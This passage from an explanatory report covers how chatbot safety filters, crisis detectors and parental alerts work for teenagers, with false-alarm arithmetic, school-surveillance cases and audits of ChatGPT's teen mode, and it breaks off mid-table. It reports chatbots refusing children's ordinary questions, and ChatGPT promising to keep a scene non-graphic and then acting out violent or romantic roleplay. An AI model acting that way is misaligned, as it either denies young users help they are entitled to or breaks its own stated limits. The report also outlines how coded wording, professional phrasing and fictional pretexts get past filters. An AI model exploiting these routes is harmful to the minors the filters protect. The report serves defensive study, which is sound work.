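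Against this, a teenager who knows that her words can reach her parents may stop writing them. The best evidence comes from medicine. In a randomised trial published in 1997, Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian high-school students listen to a recording of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. The students' willingness to come back for another visit depended on the kind of promise:

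| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions such as danger to the patient | 62% |
| Confidential without exceptions | 72% |

Promising confidentiality with a stated exception scored ten percentage points lower than promising it absolutely, but still higher than not mentioning it. The students were imagining a visit to a doctor, which is different from using a chatbot on a phone late at night. Still, the result suggests that a service with parental alerts should tell teenagers plainly, in advance, what its staff will and won't pass on. Teenagers who believe their parents can read everything have much more reason to keep quiet than those who know their parents would hear only about a serious danger.

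Alerts are harder to handle when the home is unsafe. If a boy is suicidal because his stepfather hits him, and the stepfather holds the linked account, the alert goes to the person he is afraid of. It leaves out what the boy wrote, but the stepfather still learns that the boy has been talking to someone. If the boy unlinks the account, the stepfather is notified of that too. A reviewer who has read the conversation can see the danger, so the rules should let reviewers withhold the alert and contact someone else, such as a child-protection service. OpenAI's public description of its alerts doesn't mention such an exception.

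Letting teenagers name a second adult to receive alerts, as adult users already can, would help with both objections. A girl might tell ChatGPT more if the alert would go to her aunt, and a boy with a violent stepfather could choose a teacher. The company would have to check that the second adult was suitable, because a predator might seek the role.

Torney and Radesky warn that alerts sent too rarely or too slowly may give families a false sense of safety. They add that parental controls on social media have failed to help most families, because parents don't understand them or don't switch them on. A mother who has linked her account to her son's and received no alerts for six months might conclude that he is fine. But she shouldn't rely on that without knowing how many serious cases the system misses, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

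The case for alerts is strongest when the danger is immediate and the parent is safe to tell. It weakens as the threshold for sending one drops, because each extra alert is more likely to be mistaken and more likely to make a teenager keep quiet. Schools already know this problem from software that monitors pupils' accounts. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how often parents later say the concern was real.

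## False alarms and what they cost

Very few messages to a chatbot come from someone in danger, so even an accurate filter can raise more false alarms than true ones. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate held for the roughly 100 million under-18s who reportedly use ChatGPT each week, about 150,000 of them would have such a conversation.

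Both estimates cover users of all ages, so the rates for teenagers could be quite different. OpenAI also warned that the figures might change significantly as its methods improve, because it has to count rare messages with an imperfect detector. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, its false flags would outnumber the real cases two to one, and a simple count of flags would be almost three times the true number.

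### From a rare event to a reviewer's queue

Suppose teenagers send a chatbot a million messages a day, and 500 of them (0.05%) show signs of suicidal thinking. A filter with 90% recall flags 450 of the 500. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,995 of the other 999,500. Its precision is then

450 / (450 + 9,995) ≈ 0.043

or about 4%. Only one flagged message in 23 is a real case, although the filter judges 99% of harmless messages correctly. The general formula is

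precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The last column of this table again assumes ten minutes of review per flag and an eight-hour day.

| False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% | 218 |
| 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 450 | 100 | 82% | 11 |

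The workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. A filter that caught all 500 real cases but had a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of just under 5%. A higher base rate would raise precision more than catching every case would. If signs of suicidal thinking were three times as common among teenagers as among all users, precision in the first row would rise to 12%.

A service the size of ChatGPT handles far more than a million messages a day. But one conversation can produce several flags, so reviewers would have fewer cases to read than the table suggests.

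A false-positive rate of 1% is also better than some good filters achieve. The 3.1% that the best model from Farinhas and colleagues reached at 90% recall would give a precision of about 1.4% here, though safe messages from therapy are much easier to mistake for a crisis than a question about fractions. (Monitors that judge every token need an even lower error rate per decision, because their mistakes add up over a reply.)

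Developers often report precision on test sets full of risky examples, which makes it look much higher than it would be in ordinary use. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional-support system whose crisis detector had 80.7% recall, a 3.05% false-positive rate and 96.4% precision. The paper concludes that an alarm is almost certainly genuine and that human supervisors therefore run little risk of alert fatigue. But those three figures are consistent only if the test set contained about as many normal samples as high-risk ones. If 0.05% of samples were high-risk, the same recall and false-positive rate would mean that about 1.3% of alarms were genuine.

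*Beyond Simulations* reports figures from real use, which are rare. Its researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing which ones a language model had flagged. Six conversations (1%) showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its false-positive rate was therefore 0.8%, close to the one in the first row of the table, but six of its 11 flags were correct, a larger share than in that row because the base rate was 20 times higher. With so few flags, the model's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

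### What a second check adds

A service can reduce the queue by checking messages in two stages, as OpenAI does for self-harm content. A first screen that takes little compute passes whatever it flags to a slower, more careful second check. In the example, the second check would cover 10,445 messages instead of a million.

Suppose the judge confirms 95% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. Of the screen's 9,995 false alarms, only 500 remain, and precision rises from 4% to 46%. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. But the harmless messages that reach the judge are exactly the ones that fooled the screen, and many of them may fool the judge too. If it wrongly confirms 40% of them, most of the gain disappears:

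| | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 450 | 9,995 | 4% | 218 |
| With a judge that makes unrelated mistakes | 428 | 500 | 46% | 19 |
| With a judge that makes many of the same mistakes | 428 | 3,998 | 10% | 92 |

The overlap in false alarms can be large in practice. *PGuard* reports a test on replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The PGuard monitor alone flagged 0.215% of the replies, and a separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, flagged 0.144%. The two-stage system blocked 0.056%, or 16 replies. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about 0.0003% of replies, which is probably none in a set this size. YuFeng-XGuard also flagged about a quarter of the replies that PGuard flagged, compared with about one in 700 overall. A few of the 16 may have deserved a flag, since nobody seems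 to have checked that every reply was harmless, but the second check still removed far fewer false alarms than multiplying the two rates would predict.

The second stage can't catch anything the first one missed. In the same paper's test on attempts to trick a chatbot, adding YuFeng-XGuard raised precision on replies from 95% to 100% and left recall at 86%.

Two models are likely to make the same mistakes if they read the same text and were trained on similar examples. Both are likely to flag a suicidal character's monologue, for instance. The judge is more useful if it receives context the screen didn't have, such as the earlier messages in which a boy explained that he was writing a play.

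Running one model several times is another way to get a second opinion. *Beyond Simulations* ran a language model four times on each conversation. In September 2025, one positive result was enough to flag a conversation. Clinicians read the 276 flagged conversations that Ash's own classifier had missed and found no risk in 231 (84%). In December, the researchers required three positive results out of four, and the clinicians found no risk in 33 of 68 (49%). The stricter rule seems to have had little downside, since none of the September conversations with only one or two positive results was a case in which Ash had failed to respond to a real risk.

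### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms don't affect all users equally. A girl who writes sad poems may cause one every week. The users most likely to be flagged by mistake are those who use the same words as someone in danger, such as teenagers who describe recovering from self-harm, want to help a suicidal friend, or are writing a crime story. A filter meant to keep sexual content away from minors can also easily block questions about health and sexuality, such as a thirteen-year-old's question about puberty or contraception that he may not dare to ask anyone else.

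One filter can have very different false-positive rates on different kinds of text. In *PGuard*'s tests, the version of Qwen3Guard for finished text flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Alpaca but 13% of real users' messages in WildChat. *PGuard* treats both sets as harmless, although some of the WildChat messages may not be. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same filter flagged 12.9% of the requests but only 1.8% of the replies. Alarming questions often have harmless answers, so a service that can wait for the answer should avoid many false alarms.

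Chatbots can also make this mistake without a filter, by refusing to talk. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 3,200 social media posts, nearly half of them from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to engage or gave a referral or a generic remark in place of a real answer. Depending on the source of the posts, the small model Phi-4-mini refused 21–28% of the time, Llama 3.1 10–19% and GPT-4o-mini 3–7%. The other five rarely refused.

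Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean good replies. On the Reddit posts, between 18% and 64% of each model's replies had at least one fault on a 29-item checklist, most often because the reply paid too little attention to what the person had disclosed. Goel and colleagues then tried three remedies. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but didn't reliably make the replies safer. Suppressing the hidden-state pattern linked to refusal also increased engagement, but in several cases made the replies riskier. Only a response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risk. A service that simply loosens its filters may therefore refuse less often but give riskier replies.

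Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) provide the closest measurement for children in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*. They wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, based on what parents and teachers had described online, and put them to 13 models. When nothing in the question suggested that a child was asking, 25.1% of replies refused without offering guidance, rising to 83.8% in the self-harm category.

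The 83.8% may be somewhat high, because the language model that did the scoring was stricter on average than the six others the researchers compared it with. The result also depends on what the chatbot is told about the user. When the researchers told the models that they were answering a child aged 7 to 11, the average score for all replies rose by 1.67 points on a 5-point scale. This is a good argument for teen and child settings that change how a chatbot answers, rather than only blocking more questions.

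### What happened to pupils

American schools have for years used products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of danger and alert staff. These products monitor the same age group as chatbot filters for minors and look for many of the same things.

Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. About one alert in three therefore merited attention, a better rate than in the first row of the table above, but the records don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed.

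In Lawrence, the principal's office called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had wrongly flagged their pictures as nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, and the students could prove the mistake only because some of them had kept copies. Another student said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. Students have since sued the district, and the Lawrence Journal-World reports that their complaint describes the monitoring as a search of everyone's expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

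The worst case in Lurye's report concerns a 13-year-old in Tennessee. Friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she answered in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her that morning and, according to her family, strip-searched her and kept her in jail overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The software correctly detected violent language, and her mother agrees that the words were wrong. The harm came from how the adults responded to the alert, under a state law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the product as intended.

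In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have needed urgent care, though the numbers don't show how many. A lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic. A child who is examined needlessly may never confide in anyone again.

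Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* gives figures on alerts from a joint investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district, were the subject of an alert within a year. At the district's arts school, it was about one in four. One girl there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The school's rate may be higher because arts pupils write more fiction, which seems at least as likely as their having more problems than other pupils.

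Each flag also creates a record. When the reporters in that investigation asked for documents, they received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted ones by mistake. According to Newsday, the files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

School officials in Lawrence say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counsellor in Vancouver said that even a mild alert gives her a reason to meet a pupil she doesn't know. These are real benefits, though a school might be able to offer such meetings without a false alarm. Independent evidence is limited. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found little research on whether such products work. Ten of the companies said that they use AI to flag pupils, and only six said that a human team checks the flags.

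### How far experts agree

Human reviewers can remove only the false alarms they recognise. The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, mentioned earlier, limits what any test of a filter can show. If a filter copied one clinician's judgement perfectly and another clinician marked its work, it would score about 74%, and nobody could tell from the score whether the filter was wrong or the clinicians differed.

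Part of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each approve 70% of replies at random, they agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An observed agreement of 74% then gives a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 70% is an assumption, but the result fits OpenAI's description of its clinicians' reliability as "fair", the usual label for a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), experts and a language model agreed on 78–87% of counselling dialogues, but the kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

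More careful instructions may not be enough to make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies after a joint training session. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and from measurement error. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

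The three psychiatrists disagreed in consistent ways. One first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient about everything else. Another thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. The third gave 92% of the replies the same low mark for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. The first two would probably set different thresholds for blocking a reply, and averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither holds.

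Agreement is better on narrower questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), raters used a structured form with items such as whether the chatbot had checked for suicidal thoughts. A language model's ratings matched the clinicians' consensus with a reliability of 0.81. Clinicians also seem to agree more about whether a user shows signs of risk than about what makes a good reply. The clinicians in *Beyond Simulations* gave the same verdict on 332 of 343 conversations.

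Such high figures can mislead when real cases are rare, because raters who call nearly everything safe will nearly always agree. The three psychologists who labelled messages for Farinhas and colleagues were unanimous 94.4% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.57 on a measure that corrects for chance. Clinical judgement also predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance in a meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues. A reviewer can therefore confirm that a flagged message is worrying, but can't be sure that the teenager is in danger.

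### A separate threshold for each response

How many false alarms a service should accept depends on what it does after a flag. A notice with a crisis-line number takes a second to dismiss, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, a teenager who sends 50 harmless messages a day would see a mistaken notice every other day, on average, and would soon stop reading them. Some people also dislike the service behind the number. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) avoided the 988 line because it had once checked her location. Mental health professionals in the same study accepted that a referral can feel like abandonment, but most still thought it safer than leaving the crisis to a chatbot.

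Mistakenly blocking a reply does more harm, since the user gets no answer. The simulated users in Zheng and colleagues' study explained themselves and tried again, but a child may not. An and colleagues warn that systems that rely heavily on refusal may discourage teenagers from seeking help at all. Adults mistaken for minors can also be left without answers.

A mistaken call to a parent is the hardest false alarm to undo. It can frighten the whole family, reveal something the teenager wasn't ready to share, and make her stop trusting the chatbot.

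A simple rule shows how these costs lead to different thresholds. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

With invented values for B and C, the thresholds look like this:

| Response | Benefit if right (B) | Cost if wrong (C) | Act when p is above |
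|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line notice | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Blocked reply | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Call to a parent | 150 | 100 | 40% |

With these values, a flag from the first filter in this section, which has 4% precision, would justify only a notice. A call to a parent would need a human reviewer or something like the two-stage system whose stages make unrelated mistakes, which has 46% precision. People can reasonably choose other values. A parent who has lost a child might set B a hundred times higher, and would then want a call even when the alarm is probably false.

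The meaning of the probability p also depends on the response, since p is the chance that the user is in danger for a notice or a call, but the chance that the reply is harmful for a block. If a girl writes that she wants to die and the chatbot answers well, the service would be right to raise an alarm about her but wrong to block the answer. A service that uses one score for all three responses will get at least one of them wrong.

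Finally, a classifier's score is not the probability p. A classifier trained on equal numbers of risky and harmless messages gives scores that are right for that mixture, where a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the message is risky. In real traffic, where harmless messages outnumber risky ones by 1,999 to 1, the same score means odds of 19 to 1,999, or a probability of about 1%. Even a score of 0.999 would mean a probability of only about 33%, which is enough to justify a block but not a call. To learn what its scores mean, a service needs people to read a random sample of messages at every score level, including messages the filter let through.

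## How harmful content gets past the filters

Harmful messages that a filter misses often leave no trace, whereas false alarms usually get noticed because a user complains or a reviewer dismisses them. Researchers therefore learn about misses mainly from test sets, where they know in advance which messages are harmful, and from occasional audits of real conversations.

### Evasion and ordinary distress

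Some users deliberately try to get around the safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that these attempts succeeded between 12% and 56% of the time on average, depending on the guard model.

A distressed teenager who isn't trying to hide anything can be just as hard for a filter to recognise. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, draw on decades of research into how children reveal abuse. Children mention it in passing or a piece at a time. They say it happened to a friend, ask whether it is normal, or say it happened and then take it back. Often they are testing whether they can trust the listener.

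An output filter can keep dangerous instructions from someone who wants them, but it doesn't help a girl who hints that she is in danger. The input filter or the chatbot's model has to detect the hint, and blocking her message would be a mistake even if the classifier had classified it perfectly.

### Slang, codes and formal language

A classifier works best on text that resembles its training examples. The difference between those examples and the messages it processes in use is called distribution shift. Language models write much of the training text, so it can easily lack teenagers' vocabulary. Mila's guardrail, for example, missed about one in nine harmful replies with indirect or coded wording.

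Coded wording is common among teenagers. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on two Chinese video platforms. At least 11% contained code words with a settled meaning, many of them everyday phrases. People may have invented these codes to get past moderators, but a teenager who learns one from friends is just using the normal word.

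Filters can also miss a code that only one person uses. *Beyond Simulations* describes a user of the mental-health chatbot Ash who had explained a private system of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in this code, the separate classifier missed it, but Ash's own model recognised it and offered crisis resources.

The effect of slang alone on recall is harder to measure. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested filters on 1,800 simulated messages full of misspellings, abbreviations and emojis. OpenAI's moderation model caught 42% of the crisis messages, compared with 88% in an older dataset. NVIDIA's filter caught 76%, compared with 91% in the older dataset, though its training data included some of the older messages.

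Slang probably explains little of that drop, because only 8.6% of the crisis messages contained slang or masked language. The new set also covered abuse, neglect and psychosis, for which the general filters had no matching categories. OpenAI's recall ranged from under 10% for one kind of crisis to 92% for another. A filter that the researchers' employer, Verily, designed for these crises caught 98–99% of crisis messages in both sets.

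Formal language causes misses too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, wrote requests that broke rules taken from AI regulations, then reworded them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with the same aim. The table shows recall in each case:

| Guard model | Plain request | Professional wording |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 94% | 72% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% |
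| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 44% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 34% | 3% |

The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each request, which probably explains much of its lead. Many of the rules fall outside the other models' policies, so those models' low recall is weak evidence of how well they detect self-harm content. The drop from one column to the next is more informative, because the rules stayed the same. A teenager who copies the tone of a textbook could have the same effect on a filter.

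### Stories, schoolwork and questions in pieces

Claiming a fictional or academic purpose mainly misleads the input filter and the chatbot's model, since neither can check whether the purpose is real. In *Beyond Simulations*, a claim that the information was for a harmless project raised DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies about eating disorders from 35% to 80%. GPT-5.2's rate barely changed, from 54% to 52%. Many pupils do have projects on eating disorders, so the claim is poor evidence of bad intent.

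An output filter can ignore the stated purpose of a request, but it has to distinguish usable instructions from ordinary fiction. YouthSafe, the guard model that Yu and colleagues trained for young users, wrongly flagged a roleplay with a horror-film villain as violent, although its threatening words were harmless. In another roleplay, it missed the harm in a character's indifferent reply to a teenager who mentioned being bullied.

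A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a question spread over several turns, just as it can miss drift. The teenager may have no plan and just ask the next thing that occurs to her.

### Languages other than English

The best recent figures by language come from the multilingual version of HaloGuard, the streaming monitor by Lenin and colleagues. They tested it on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages:

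| Language | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% |

The monitor catches about 95% of harmful replies in English but 78% in Hindi. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy because it would flag more harmless replies, and the monitor already flags nearly three times as many of those in Hindi as in English. Each training example was in a single language, so the monitor only partly covers bilingual teenagers who switch languages mid-sentence.

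*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared two guard models with human judgements. One model agreed with people on 100% of replies in Korean but 70% in Swahili, and the other agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. These figures are rough because each language had only 50 prompts and people judged translations of the replies.

Guard models' performance seems to depend more on their training data than on the language. In *IndicGuard* (2026), guard models trained separately for each language judged users' messages correctly 84.2% of the time in Hindi and 86.4% in English. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a model trained on several languages averaged 81.7 across languages, compared with 64.2 for an English-trained version of the same underlying model. To reduce the expense of training on every language, *CREST* (2025) proposes grouping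 100 languages by similarity and training on 13 of them.

The chatbots' own models have improved faster than the filters. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of harmful requests in ten languages with 13 recent models. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, safety results differed by at most one percentage point between widely used and less-supported languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English. A teenager writing to a leading chatbot in Swahili may therefore get a safe answer from the model even if the separate filter adds little protection. But these tests used openly harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models detect a hint of distress in Swahili.

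### Images, voice and users without a history

Many guard models can read only text. Lenin and colleagues, for instance, removed the image-processing part of the model they built HaloGuard on. A service that uses a text-only guard needs another classifier for photographs, which may judge a picture without the conversation around it. The Raine family described a failure of this kind in their allegation about their son's last photograph.

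A text filter can check speech only after software has transcribed it. The transcript may garble slang, and it leaves out crying, whispering and long silences. A chatbot that processes the sound directly may pick up cues that the filter misses.

A logged-out user has no stated age, no earlier chats for a safety summary and no linked parent. OpenAI's stricter output blocking for logged-out users can stop a dangerous reply, but it can't alert anyone at home. A teenager who gave a false adult age has a chat history, but the later stages apply adult rules to it.

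### Harm that no category covers

Suppose a boy asks for help with fractions and mentions that he is hiding in his room because his stepfather has been drinking. The chatbot explains the fractions and ignores the rest, and an output filter does not flag the reply.

Egal and Taskin examined the published definitions of 17 safety category systems and benchmarks, including those of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation model. Of the 144 categories they could classify, 104 describe what the model writes, 25 describe what the user intends, and 15 concern the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who reports that another person is hurting them. Child abuse appears often, but as content that the model must not produce or the user must not request.

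Some filters outside the audit cover abuse, including Verily's and the one Lompo designed for young users, so the omission is avoidable. But adding the category isn't enough. Egal and Taskin point out that a flag normally leads the system to block, filter or refuse, which would silence the child, and that an alert to a parent may reach the abuser.

They also sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. All six recognised abuse when a child described it as happening to a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. None of the 30 replies included the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

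### What the remedies cost

Retraining on missed cases can help a great deal. It cut the number of harmful replies that Lenin and colleagues' multilingual monitor missed from 1,531 to 360. As with the English version, the true gain is probably smaller, because the new training examples came from failures on the same test. When Yu and colleagues trained YouthSafe without synthetic examples, its recall fell from 89% to 67%. When they left out real chats, recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 88% to 80%. A developer therefore needs both kinds of data, and must keep asking teenagers to share private conversations as their language changes.

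New training can also cause false alarms. BabelGuard, a guard model trained on BabelSafe, caught 97% of the harmful requests in professional language but flagged 19% of the harmless ones. The gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged almost none of the harmless requests.

Filters miss fewer attacks and wrongly block fewer harmless answers when they check the user's message and the reply together. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one small guard model let through 55.7% of attacks when it read only the user's message and 30.3% when it read the reply too. The share of answers to harmless questions that it wrongly blocked fell from 26.2% to 17.1%. However, this method delays the reply, because the system must hold all of it back until the check is done.

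*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) studied remarks that young people find hurtful but others consider harmless. It found that GPT-4o and GLM-4 detected these remarks better when given information about the context, but supplying that information means collecting more data about a child.

Lower thresholds create more work for reviewers. The researchers who audited Ash tightened their rule because the looser one produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing.

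### Why two filters may be little better than one

Adding another filter seems like an easy way to catch what the first one missed. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful replies. Of 1,000 harmful replies, the first lets 100 through. If the second misses 10% of those, only 10 get past both:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

This is correct only if the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by the first makes a miss by the second no more likely. In general,

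share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If one filter misses 10% of harmful replies and a second misses half of those, 5% get through. If both filters always miss the same replies, the second blocks nothing extra and 10% still get through.

Errors can overlap even when the filters are unrelated, because some replies are hard for any filter. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 replies are explicit and 100 are coded, and each filter misses 2% of the explicit ones and 82% of the coded ones. Each filter still misses 100 replies, or 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 68 replies get past both, almost all of them coded.

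The general filters that Yu and colleagues tested shared some weaknesses. All of them missed at least 60% of the privacy risks and 57% of the harms to development and learning. On self-harm, grooming and mental health, three filters each missed more than 84% of cases, but a fourth, Aegis, missed only 25%. Adding Aegis to one of the other three would help far more than combining those three.

ROOST compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which work together as long as their holes don't line up. The holes are less likely to line up if the layers use different information. Ash's classifier checks what the user writes, while its conversational model works from the conversation. In the audit of 20,000 chats, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The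 true share of missed cases in which it did so could be lower, because the 80 don't include any that the audit's screening model also missed.

Each added filter also brings its own false alarms. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four image filters on 1.5 million ordinary web photographs. Each filter flagged between 0.9% and 3.4% of them, and together they flagged 6.1%, nearly the sum of the four rates. If most of the flagged photographs were harmless, a service that blocked every photograph that any filter flagged would make almost all of the four filters' mistakes.

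### Moving to another chatbot

A teenager who is refused by one chatbot can ask another. *Beyond Simulations* tested seven models, without their apps' extra safeguards, on the same 30 questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The share of potentially harmful replies ranged from 6% for Ash, whose maker ran the study, to 52% for the worst of the others. Someone who tries two or three products therefore has a good chance of finding one that is more likely to give a harmful reply.

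A minor can also use an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Messages to it never pass through the developer's servers, so no company can filter them, review them or alert a parent. Free guard models can screen the messages for harmful content, but whoever runs the chatbot decides whether to install one.

No one knows how many teenagers switch to another chatbot after a refusal. Switching takes some effort, and a child in a brief crisis may not bother, so blocking can still prevent harm. But a company that tracks only its own service can't tell a teenager who has recovered from one who has left. This uncertainty is another reason to prefer safe completion to a bare refusal.

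## Tests with simulated young users

OpenAI can see how its safeguards perform in real teenagers' chats but publishes little about it, so outsiders test them by opening accounts and posing as teenagers. The Family Online Safety Institute did this in November 2025 and found weak age checks, slow enforcement and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI launched teen mode nine months later, so those results are out of date.

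The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026, covers ChatGPT's teen mode. Testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before teen mode launched on 18 August and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe for them. OpenAI replied that the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

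Common Sense Media, the parent organisation of the Youth AI Safety Institute, takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, according to the Associated Press report *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026). The institute says it has sole control over its standards and results. Money from OpenAI would be a reason to go easy on ChatGPT, which the institute clearly didn't do. But Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's media, so it isn't neutral.

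### How the testers worked

The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August on paid accounts. Some belonged to invented 13-year-olds with a linked parent, and others to invented 17-year-olds without one. In the second round, from 25 August to 28 September, testers repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts and added free accounts and other ages. ChatGPT never requested proof of age on any of these accounts.

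The Youth AI Safety Institute used 390 different prompts about mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists picked out the 201 that warranted a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline, a specific kind of professional, a general medical resource or a trusted adult. A clinical panel separately rated the quality of the replies.

Choosing the 201 prompts in advance was good practice, because nobody could change the test after seeing the answers. But the institute didn't calculate how closely its raters agreed. That matters little when they check whether a reply contains a hotline, but a good deal when they judge whether the reply is good, since psychiatrists often disagree about that.

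The institute also sets a pass mark of 95% for recognising a crisis in five areas of severe harm. ChatGPT scored below that mark in three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. The other two areas are dangerous substances and sexual exploitation.

### What ChatGPT refused

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual and romantic roleplay before and after the launch. It generally withheld self-harm instructions and plans for restricting food. The clinicians judged that much of what it wrote in a crisis was sound, and that some areas had improved since July. In chats on one 13-year-old's account, it refused to help hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, recognised symptoms of physical danger and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician.

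OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. In one test, ChatGPT said it would keep a shooting scene non-graphic and then acted it out. In another, it refused to act out a scene with a gun and began acting it out in the next sentence. A guard model that checks mainly for a refusal could easily approve the second reply.

ChatGPT also engaged in romantic roleplay when testers didn't call it that. It refused open declarations of love, but if a tester asked the sort of question a jealous girlfriend might ask, it answered as the boyfriend.

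The launch changed little about how ChatGPT talks to lonely teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the replies were mostly the same in both rounds, sometimes almost word for word. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her she didn't have to stop. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from a stranger or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

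### Referrals to help

ChatGPT did worse at directing teenagers in crisis to outside help. These are the shares of replies to the 201 prompts that contained each element:

| In the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
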